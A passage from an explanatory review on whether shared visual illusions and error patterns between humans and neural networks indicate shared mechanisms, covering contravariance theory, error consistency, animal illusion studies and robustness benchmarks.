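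Sexton and Love tried to go beyond correlation by feeding brain activity into a network. They recorded the brain's response to a picture, used a fitted linear formula to convert it into the format of one of the network's layers, and let the later layers name the object. The network still named objects correctly more often than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment and from about 58% to under 2% in another. Bowers and colleagues object that the formula could have converted the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture. The experiment shows that the network can use some of the information in the brain's response, but it doesn't show that the brain and the network represent that information in the same way.

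### Could a hard task force the same solution?

Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that a hard enough task may lead different systems to similar mechanisms, so a shared task and a shared mechanism need not be competing explanations of shared errors. Under their contravariance principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, and any two of those solutions are likely to be more similar. For example, very different networks can tell a circle from a square on a plain background, but far fewer can sort photographs into 1,000 categories despite changes in viewpoint, size and lighting.

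Cao and Yamins support the principle with evidence from networks trained only to name objects. Without any training on neural data, these networks predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of the monkey brain. Untrained networks, shallower networks and layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area all predicted the responses less well. They think this would be a remarkable coincidence if the networks and the brain had nothing important in common.

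They acknowledge the philosopher Colin Howson's objection that such an argument works only if a false theory is very unlikely to predict well. The same question arose with the 0.05. The comparisons with other networks are evidence that good predictions are hard to achieve, but the network that relied on pixel patches suggests that at least one kind of score can be high for the wrong reason.

Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. This means that A can't have more solutions than B, but it doesn't imply that the solutions to A resemble each other. A harder task might rule out 900 of 1,000 possible designs and leave 100 that have little in common. Cao and Yamins recognize that how tightly a real task constrains its solutions is therefore an empirical question.

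Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, have since proved a precise version for certain pairs of networks. They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula converts the activity of one into that of the other for every image in the task:

*z*<sub>B</sub> = *Tz*<sub>A</sub> + *a*

Here *z*<sub>A</sub> and *z*<sub>B</sub> are the lists of activity values in the two networks before each unit applies its nonlinear step, *T* is a fixed table of weights, and *a* is a fixed list of offsets. Under this definition, a unit in network B may correspond to a mixture of many units in network A. Strong alignment requires each unit in A to correspond to a single unit in B, apart from a possible change of scale.

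The theorem covers two networks that are weakly aligned in two neighbouring layers. In the earlier of these layers, it guarantees that

share of units that match one to one ≥ *m* / *d*

where *d* is the number of units in network A's layer and *m* is the smallest number of them that any network of this design must use to solve the task. If a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80, then at least 80% have a direct counterpart. If an easy task requires only five, the theorem guarantees only 5%.

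The proof depends on the nonlinear step. Many common networks set every negative value to zero, which puts a sharp bend in a unit's response. A linear formula can't remove or move that bend. If the two layers mixed their units differently, the bends would fall in different places, and the next layers would no longer be weakly aligned. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that for minimal solutions to hard tasks, weak alignment in the last layer extends to the earlier ones. They conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable.

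That conclusion depends on how well the assumptions fit real networks and brains. The networks in the theorems have similar layered designs and no spare units, but real networks seem to have a great deal of spare capacity. Bowers and colleagues cite an experiment in which standard networks learned to sort about a million pictures of random static into 1,000 arbitrary categories, which people could never do. The definitions also compare the networks only on the task's own images. In practice the match is approximate, and an approximate match on photographs may not carry over to a line drawing unlike any of them.

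There is some evidence that existing tasks don't constrain networks very tightly, since the adversarially trained networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with one another no more than they agreed with people. A defender of contravariance could answer that classifying ImageNet images is still too easy, or that the networks aren't minimal. To keep such answers from excusing every failure to agree, researchers would need to estimate a task's difficulty, for instance through *m*, before they see whether its solutions agree.

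Another objection comes from biology. Cao and Yamins expect a model to resemble the brain if the task permits only one kind of solution, but not if evolution happened to take one of many possible routes. Bowers and colleagues think accidents of history matter a great deal, because evolution modifies what already exists. People, for example, walk upright on a spine that developed in four-legged animals. They also cite a simulation in which virtual robots selected only for doing something new ended up walking further than robots selected for walking. A solution can therefore depend on how it was reached as well as on the problem, and object classifiers and the human visual system developed in very different ways.

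Even a tight constraint might not cover the computations that illusions test. A network can name a photographed dog without measuring the length of its legs to within a few per cent. Object recognition could therefore require networks and people to represent dogs alike without requiring them to represent length alike. Cao and Yamins expect some shared failures, but only where a model's learning rule and starting conditions are biologically realistic.

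### When a failure to match means little

A mismatch between human and network errors can also be misleading. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, distinguishes competence, what a system knows or can do internally, from performance, what it does in a particular test. For example, babies know something about gravity but drop their toys anyway because their hands are clumsy. Their knowledge shows when they watch a puppet show, where they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

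A network might share the human mechanism for an illusion but not show the illusion, for example because it has no eye movements or because none of its labels describes what a person would report.

Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or adapting the task to each. Elsayed and colleagues did the first by giving their models a simulated eye and the second by showing people the images only briefly. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* describes later work in which a task's extra demands also hid what a model could do.

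This seems to permit the habit of counting successes and explaining away failures, which Guest and Martin criticize. One of Firestone's own examples shows how to avoid that. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim, who learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. The vocal tract couldn't explain that failure, so the case for a real difference became stronger. Someone who blames a network's failure on its lack of eye movements should likewise simulate them and accept the result.

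### Pigeons, fish and newly sighted children

We can test whether shared errors imply shared mechanisms by comparing animals, because we know much more about how animal species are related to each other than about how networks are related to people. *Forest before the trees in the aquatic world* states the usual assumption that species susceptible to the same illusion have similar perceptual mechanisms.

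The Ebbinghaus illusion fits poorly with the assumption that shared errors indicate shared mechanisms. Santacà, Quigley and Fusani (2025), in *Circles of deception*, found that guppies are highly susceptible to it. *The Challenge of Illusory Perception of Animals* reports that pigeons and bamboo sharks have shown the reverse effect, in which a disc among large discs looks larger. Pigeons are much more closely related to people than guppies are. If the direction of this illusion were a good guide to shared mechanisms, we would expect it to follow ancestry more closely.

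Differences in test method may account for some of the differences in results, much as a network's results can depend on the choice of readout. One group of researchers found that four-day-old chicks see the Ebbinghaus illusion as people do. Another group, using a different procedure, found the opposite in bantam chickens. *Consistently Inconsistent Perceptual Illusions in Nonhuman Primates* lists individual macaques and capuchins that erred as people do in some illusion experiments but not in others.

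Whichever explanation is right, these results make a match in direction weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. If the reversals are real, related visual systems can produce opposite errors. If they come from the method, a single test can't establish the direction even for one species. In the invented example, we might lower the chance of a match in direction to 0.7 with a shared mechanism and 0.6 without one. A match would then raise the probability of a shared mechanism only from 0.20 to 0.23.

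A species can also share one illusion with people and reverse another. Pigeons see the Ponzo illusion, according to *What can fish brains tell us about visual perception?*, but have shown a reversed Zöllner illusion. In *Dynamic Corridor Illusion in Pigeons*, six pigeons overestimated the size of a target when the background made it look far away, as people do. The study presents this as evidence that pigeons and primates share a process for judging size from depth cues in pictures.

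A shared task could explain that result just as well, since pigeons and people both have to judge the size of distant objects. In the same study, the pigeons also gave more weight to the picture's depth cues than to motion cues, as people do. Two different computations would be less likely to share this more specific pattern as well, so it is better evidence of a shared process than the direction of the illusion.

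Evidence from newly sighted children bears on the idea that an observer has to learn illusions from experience of natural scenes. Gandhi and colleagues reported in 2015 that children in India who had been blind from birth were susceptible to the Müller-Lyer and Ponzo illusions immediately after surgeons removed their cataracts. *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery* contrasts this finding with the common belief that such illusions depend on visual experience.

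If these children saw the illusions immediately, a lifetime of looking at corners, roads and buildings can't be necessary. This is evidence against a shared-task explanation in which people and networks both learn the error from the images they encounter. Evolution could still have built the relevant statistics into the human visual system. A network might then learn from photographs what people inherit, and both could carry out the same computation.

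But experience may change the strength of an illusion. *Low vision aids and age are associated with Müller-Lyer illusion* reports that children aged 4 to 17 with impaired vision from birth experienced a stronger Müller-Lyer illusion than children with healthy eyes. The illusion was weaker in older children and in those who had used low-vision aids. This could reflect practice at seeing, general mental development or sharper images, so it doesn't show that the children were learning the statistics of natural scenes.

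Researchers could measure the illusion in a network before training and at regular intervals during it. If the untrained network already shows the illusion and training weakens it, its development resembles the children's. If the illusion appears only after training on millions of photographs, the network has acquired it differently, even if the final error is the same size.

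## Can human errors predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar images?

People's mistakes on distorted photographs predict a network's mistakes better than chance, but not well, and another network's mistakes are often a better guide. Prediction also gets harder as networks improve, because the strongest ones now recognize many distorted images that people can't.

An engineer who has tested people on foggy pictures might hope to use their errors to predict how fog will affect a network that identifies objects in a car's camera images. The engineer might want to predict how far the network's accuracy will fall, which pictures it will get wrong, or which wrong answers it will give. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A person and a network can both identify 80% of the pictures correctly but fail on different ones, or fail on the same picture and give different wrong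 answers.

### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a measure of whether two observers get the same images wrong. The observers agree on an image if both name it correctly or both get it wrong. Accurate observers will often agree by chance, so the measure subtracts that part:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

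Expected agreement is how often a person and a network would agree if their errors were independent. If each is 80% correct, expected agreement is (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. If they actually agree on 75% of the images, their error consistency is (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22. A value of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same images.

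For 1,000 images, this example works out as follows:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 675 | 125 |
| Person wrong | 125 | 75 |

The network errs on 75 of the 200 images the person got wrong (37.5%), compared with 20% of all images and 15.6% of those the person got right. The person's errors therefore help predict the network's, but 125 of the network's 200 errors are on images the person named correctly.

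Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give the number a simple interpretation. When two observers are equally accurate, a value of 0.22 is what we would expect if one copied the other's result, right or wrong, on 22% of the images and worked independently on the rest. The chance that the network errs where the person erred is then

error consistency + (1 − error consistency) × overall error rate

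which again gives about 37.5%. Even a value of 1 would not prove that the observers work alike.

### Accuracy improved faster than agreement

The 2020 study compared 16 CNNs with people on ordinary photographs, outlines, silhouettes and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. On the shape-texture pictures, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.068 with people, while people had 0.331 with each other. CORnet-S, a recurrent network designed to resemble the visual cortex, did no better, at 0.066. But the two networks had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other.

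If all these observers had been 80% correct, each would have misclassified 20% of the images. On the images that one person got wrong, ResNet-50 would be wrong only 25% of the time, and another person would be wrong 46% of the time. On the images that CORnet-S got wrong, ResNet-50 would be wrong 77% of the time.

A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 52 networks and 90 people on 17 sets of altered images. Five sets changed the kind of picture, for example by turning photographs into sketches or silhouettes. The other twelve applied blur, noise, low contrast, rotation, false colours and similar distortions. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose from 16 categories. These are some of the averages over all the sets:

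| Network | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP's ViT | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | About 1 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | About 1 million | 43.4% | 0.165 |

The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but a network's accuracy did not reliably predict whether it made human errors. Noisy Student got nearly twice as many images right as AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more like people's.

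The averages combine two different patterns. On sketches, silhouettes, outlines, blurred photographs and shape-texture conflicts, people were more accurate than the networks, and the more accurate networks also made more human-like errors. On the other twelve sets, where networks could be more accurate than people, the more accurate networks did not show higher error consistency.

Part of this split could follow from the arithmetic. In this invented example, a person gets 200 of 1,000 images wrong, and a network improves in two stages:

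| Network's errors | Errors shared with the person | Error consistency | Chance that the network errs where the person erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 120 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 200 | 120 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 50 | 30 | 0.17 | 15% |

The network first stops making 200 errors that the person never made, so the two become more alike. To improve much further, it has to get some images right that the person gets wrong. People's errors then become a poor guide to this network, even though the person still shares 60% of its errors. A low score for a network that outperforms people therefore doesn't necessarily mean it sees in a stranger way. Klein and colleagues suggest comparing networks on images that people get right half the time. The score then equals the share of results copied from people, whatever the network's accuracy.

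### Why other networks are better guides

Networks trained on the same photographs may make the same errors because they learn the same shortcuts, cues that happen to identify objects in those photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested this in 2021 by changing either a network's design or its training images. On sketches, ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.74 with VGG-16, a different CNN trained on the same photographs, but only 0.44 with another ResNet-50 trained on photographs repainted in the styles of paintings. On outlines, the values were 0.68 and 0.10. On silhouettes, they were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67, so the training images don't always matter more than the design.

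Reznik and colleagues found that, among the adversarially trained networks they tested, one network's responses predicted another's no better than people's responses did. But they found their images by searching for cases on which such networks disagree. Sketches and blurred photographs aren't selected this way, so they are closer to the images on which an engineer would want to predict a network's behavior.

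The shortcut explanation also suggests that human errors should predict a network's behavior better when the network has trained on so many kinds of picture that the same shortcuts no longer work. The 2021 results partly fit this. On sketches, CLIP and some other networks trained on very large collections made errors closer to people's than to those of standard networks. But Noisy Student also trained on a very large collection, and its errors were still unlike people's, so quantity alone isn't enough.

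### How precise are these scores?

Many published differences between networks are too small to trust. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers and found that even with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval for error consistency was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks in the 2021 study. When they reanalysed that study's data, people were clearly more consistent with each other than with networks, but every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. They recommend at least 1,000 images per observer.

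The 2021 results allow an informal check on this because they include two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without adversarial perturbations. These scored 0.208 and 0.178, so we can learn little about the designs of two other networks from a gap of 0.03 between them.

The second of these networks belongs to a series of five with increasing amounts of adversarial training. Their scores rise steadily from 0.178 to 0.240, while accuracy falls from 54.5% to 50.1%. The steady rise is more convincing than a single comparison, though the total increase is only about twice the difference between the two ordinary ResNet-50s. If the rise is real, adversarial training makes a network's errors somewhat easier to predict from people's but makes the network worse at recognizing distorted images.

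Very high or low accuracy causes another problem. Suppose that people recognize 60% of some heavily distorted images and a network recognizes 10%. Even if people recognize every image that the network does, error consistency can't exceed 0.14. The network then fails on every image that people fail on, but it also fails on most of the others, so people's errors add little to a forecast of the network's errors.

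### Newer networks and harder distortions

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that large collections of web images already contain blur, noise and compression damage. A network trained on them may do well on blurred photographs because its training images included blur. They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare on the web, and tested 58 image networks and 19 people, again with 16 categories.

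They also trained one large ViT on images with these distortions, to find out how much usable information was left. The last column gives its accuracy before and after that training:

| Distortion | Best network compared with best person | ViT, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Small tiles replaced by pictures of similar colour | Similar | 45.2%, 80.6% |
| Picture rebuilt from bent vertical lines | Similar | 51.2%, 93.6% |
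| Strips and colours shifted sideways | Similar | 69.8%, 96.8% |
| Alternate squares made lighter and darker | Network much better | 88.2%, 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes drawn on top | Network much better | 64.4%, 89.8% |
| Patches of other pictures stuck on top | Network much better | 24.6%, 67.4% |

Human accuracy would have been a fair guide to the best network's accuracy on the first three distortions, but much too low an estimate on the last three. Li and colleagues chose the pattern of lighter and darker squares to test adjustment to local lighting, which some accounts also use to explain brightness illusions. The best network handled this pattern far better than the best person did.

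Error consistency between people and the networks ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for older networks. Li and colleagues conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and think the networks probably use background pixels, among other cues. The conclusion is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it, because a network that outperforms people can score low for the arithmetical reason above.

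Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, deal with this problem by grouping distortions according to how hard they are for people. They score each distortion as

*Δ* = (*l*<sub>distorted</sub> − *l*<sub>clean</sub>) / *s*<sub>clean</sub>

where *l* is people's average accuracy after a logit transformation, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and *s*<sub>clean</sub> is the standard deviation of the transformed accuracies on undistorted images. The further *Δ* falls below zero, the harder the distortion is. They applied this to 65 combinations of distortion and strength from the 2021 collection and found four groups, which range from images about as easy as undistorted ones to images that people named no better than chance.

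On moderately hard images, CNNs made errors more like people's than ViTs did. On very hard images, ViTs were closer to people, and the CNNs' agreement with people fell almost to zero for strong blur and strong noise. Models trained on images with text were close to people at both levels of difficulty. Xu and colleagues call these vision-language models, but they tested CLIP and BLIP, not systems such as GPT or Claude. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other.

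A single ranking of networks by how human their errors are can therefore mislead, because the order depends on which difficulties the ranking includes. An engineer who chose a CNN for its human-like errors in light fog might find that human errors no longer predicted the CNN's errors in thick fog, when prediction matters most.

Image generators have also done well on the older collection. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers*, from 2023, reports that Imagen, a generator never trained to classify, made the most human-like errors of any model up to that time when used as a classifier, overtaking a ViT with 22 billion parameters. Imagen's agreement with people was still substantially lower than people's agreement with each other.

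*CogGym* (2026) made a broader comparison between people and current models that answer in text, using 82 experiments with images. Claude Opus 4.7's answers accounted for 45% of the variation in people's typical answers and GPT-5.2's for 47%, compared with 95% for a human reference group. These results only suggest that a person's answer is still a limited guide to what such a model will say about a picture, because the experiments didn't measure error consistency on distorted photographs.

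A vision-language model's (VLM's) errors may be easier to predict from those of its vision encoder, the network that processes its images, than from human errors. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* found that on pictures whose shape and texture conflict, VLMs made errors similar to those of other VLMs and of their own vision encoders.

### When should people and networks fail together?

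Human errors should best predict a network's errors when a distortion removes information that both people and the network need, and both can use what remains. Blur is the obvious candidate because it removes fine detail, so an observer has to rely on coarse shape and colour. If a particular dog's coarse shape resembles a cat's, people and the network may both get the picture wrong.

The results for blur support this only for some networks. When the blur was strong enough to make recognition very hard for people, the models trained with text agreed unusually well with people about which images were recognizable, while the CNNs hardly agreed with them. One explanation is that blur removes the fine texture that some networks rely on, so they fail on most images, including those whose coarse shape is clear to a person.

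The blur also has to be weak enough that people can still make something out. At the greatest strengths, people performed at chance and their errors no longer agreed with each other's, so there was no common human pattern for a network to match. Xu and colleagues recommend leaving such images out of comparisons.

A distortion that stops people from recognizing an image may still leave plenty of information in it. The ViT's accuracy on pictures rebuilt from vertical lines rose from 51.2% to 93.6% after training, so its original failures weren't due to missing information. Li and colleagues suspect that the trained network uses features that people would not. Whether or not they are right, the difficulty people have with an image doesn't limit what a network can do with it.

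Human errors should also be a poor guide when a network depends on a cue that people ignore. A change to that cue can ruin the network's accuracy without affecting people, as small adversarial perturbations do. If the cue survives a distortion that confuses people, the network may keep working. Before relying on human errors, an engineer can check for such cues by removing one kind of information from the images at a time, as Burgert and colleagues did.

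### Predicting the wrong answer

If one observer calls a dog a cat and another calls it a boat, error consistency treats these as the same error. To compare the answers themselves, Xu and colleagues also used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers give the same wrong label when both are wrong. If the person and the network in the 1,000-image example gave the same wrong label on 30 of the 75 images they both got wrong, the person's 200 wrong answers would predict the network's wrong answer only 15% of the time.

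At very low contrast, people agreed strongly about which images they could recognize but rarely gave the same wrong answers, perhaps because a faint image doesn't suggest any particular alternative. Moderate distortions more often produced what Xu and colleagues call false leads, where a distorted object looks like one specific other thing. Several networks made the same mistakes as people on these images, and agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other.

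False leads are the closest thing in this research to a visual illusion, since they draw many observers to the same wrong answer. Human answers should also be most useful for predicting a network's answers in these cases. If ten people call a distorted bottle a boat, the picture probably contains something boat-like that a network could also pick up. If all ten give different answers, there is little reason to expect the network to repeat any of them.

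### Can training on human judgements help?

If networks don't fail as people do, researchers can try training them to be more like people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) did this with similarity judgements from people who had looked at three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. The researchers adjusted a large image network, the teacher, to reproduce both those choices and people's uncertainty about them. The teacher then judged many more sets of three ImageNet photographs, and the researchers trained other networks to match its judgements.

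Training made the networks much better at predicting human choices. When the three pictures came from broadly different categories, the original networks agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, they agreed 66% to 69% of the time. An individual person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. The trained networks also tended to be less certain about the sets that took people longer to judge, while the original networks hardly showed this pattern.

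All the networks also did better on ImageNet-A, a collection of unfamiliar natural photographs that networks tend to get wrong and people find easier. The largest gain was 9.5 percentage points. People don't make most of the errors that networks make on these photographs, so removing those errors should make a network behave more like people.

But this is indirect evidence about predicting errors. The main results don't include error consistency on distorted photographs, and a network can become more accurate without its remaining errors becoming more like people's. The training could also affect which wrong answers a network gives. One of the original networks represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits, and training moved them closer to other animals. After training, the network might mistake a blurred lizard for another animal more often than for a plant, as a person probably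 would. Measuring misclassification agreement before and after training would test this.

Making a network resemble people in one respect doesn't always make its errors more human. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) reports that further training on altered photographs made a ResNet rely more on shape, as people do, but made its errors less human. A ViT also came to rely more on shape, but its errors did not become significantly more or less human.

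Muttenthaler and colleagues add that perfect agreement with people may be undesirable, because human judgement has flaws. An engineer may have to choose between a network that fails where people would expect it to and one that fails less often.

### Stronger networks, weaker models of vision

For years, networks that recognized objects better also matched primate vision better. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that this has stopped. Across three benchmarks, the match with primate vision levels off, and in some cases gets worse, as networks reach or exceed human accuracy. They suggest that the networks may use visual strategies that primates don't, and argue that vision science should develop its own algorithms based on biological vision.

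This appears to conflict with the 2021 finding that training on much larger collections often made errors more human-like. Both could happen if, as in the invented network that improved in two stages, agreement rises as a network approaches human accuracy and falls once the network exceeds it. That could explain a drop in error consistency, but not a poorer match with neural activity, which doesn't depend on shared errors in this way. A real difference in strategy is a likelier explanation for the poorer neural match.

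Because of this trend, engineers have to repeat the comparison with humans for each new network. Human errors that predicted how a ResNet-50 behaves may not predict how a much stronger successor will, even if both networks judge a Müller-Lyer figure as humans do.

### What can an engineer infer from a shared illusion?

A shared illusion is most useful for predicting errors on similar images in a similar task. Technical drawings often mark a length with a line that has an arrowhead at each end. If a network underestimates such lines in a Müller-Lyer test, an engineer should suspect that it will also underestimate them in technical drawings. The test has to use the product's own output, because a decoder fitted by a researcher may produce an error that the product wouldn't.

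The engineer can't infer from the same test that the network will confuse the same blurred animals that people do, or that human accuracy in fog will predict the network's. The illusion studies described so far didn't compare a network's illusions with its errors on other unfamiliar images. The nearest evidence comes from *MindSet*. Most of its networks scored high on Brain-Score, which includes error consistency among its many measures, but most did not show the Müller-Lyer illusion. Given the trouble with the decoders, this is only weak evidence against a close link between sharing human illusions and sharing human errors.

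A direct test would measure how strongly about 50 networks, including retrained copies, show several illusions, and then measure the networks' error consistency with people on at least 1,000 distorted photographs. If networks with more human-like illusions also made more human-like errors than other networks of the same accuracy, illusion scores would help predict those errors. Researchers would need to choose the illusions and readouts in advance, because if they tried enough combinations, some would predict the errors by chance.

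Not finding an illusion doesn't show that a network is reliable either. The network may measure every line correctly and still fail on rotated photographs, or it may have an illusion that the readout didn't detect.

Until someone runs such a test, engineers can use human errors to decide which images to check first. In the example with an error consistency of 0.22, checking the 200 images a person got wrong would uncover 75 of the network's errors, compared with about 40 for 200 images chosen at random. But this check is not enough to approve the network, because it would miss the other 125 errors, which are on images the person got right.
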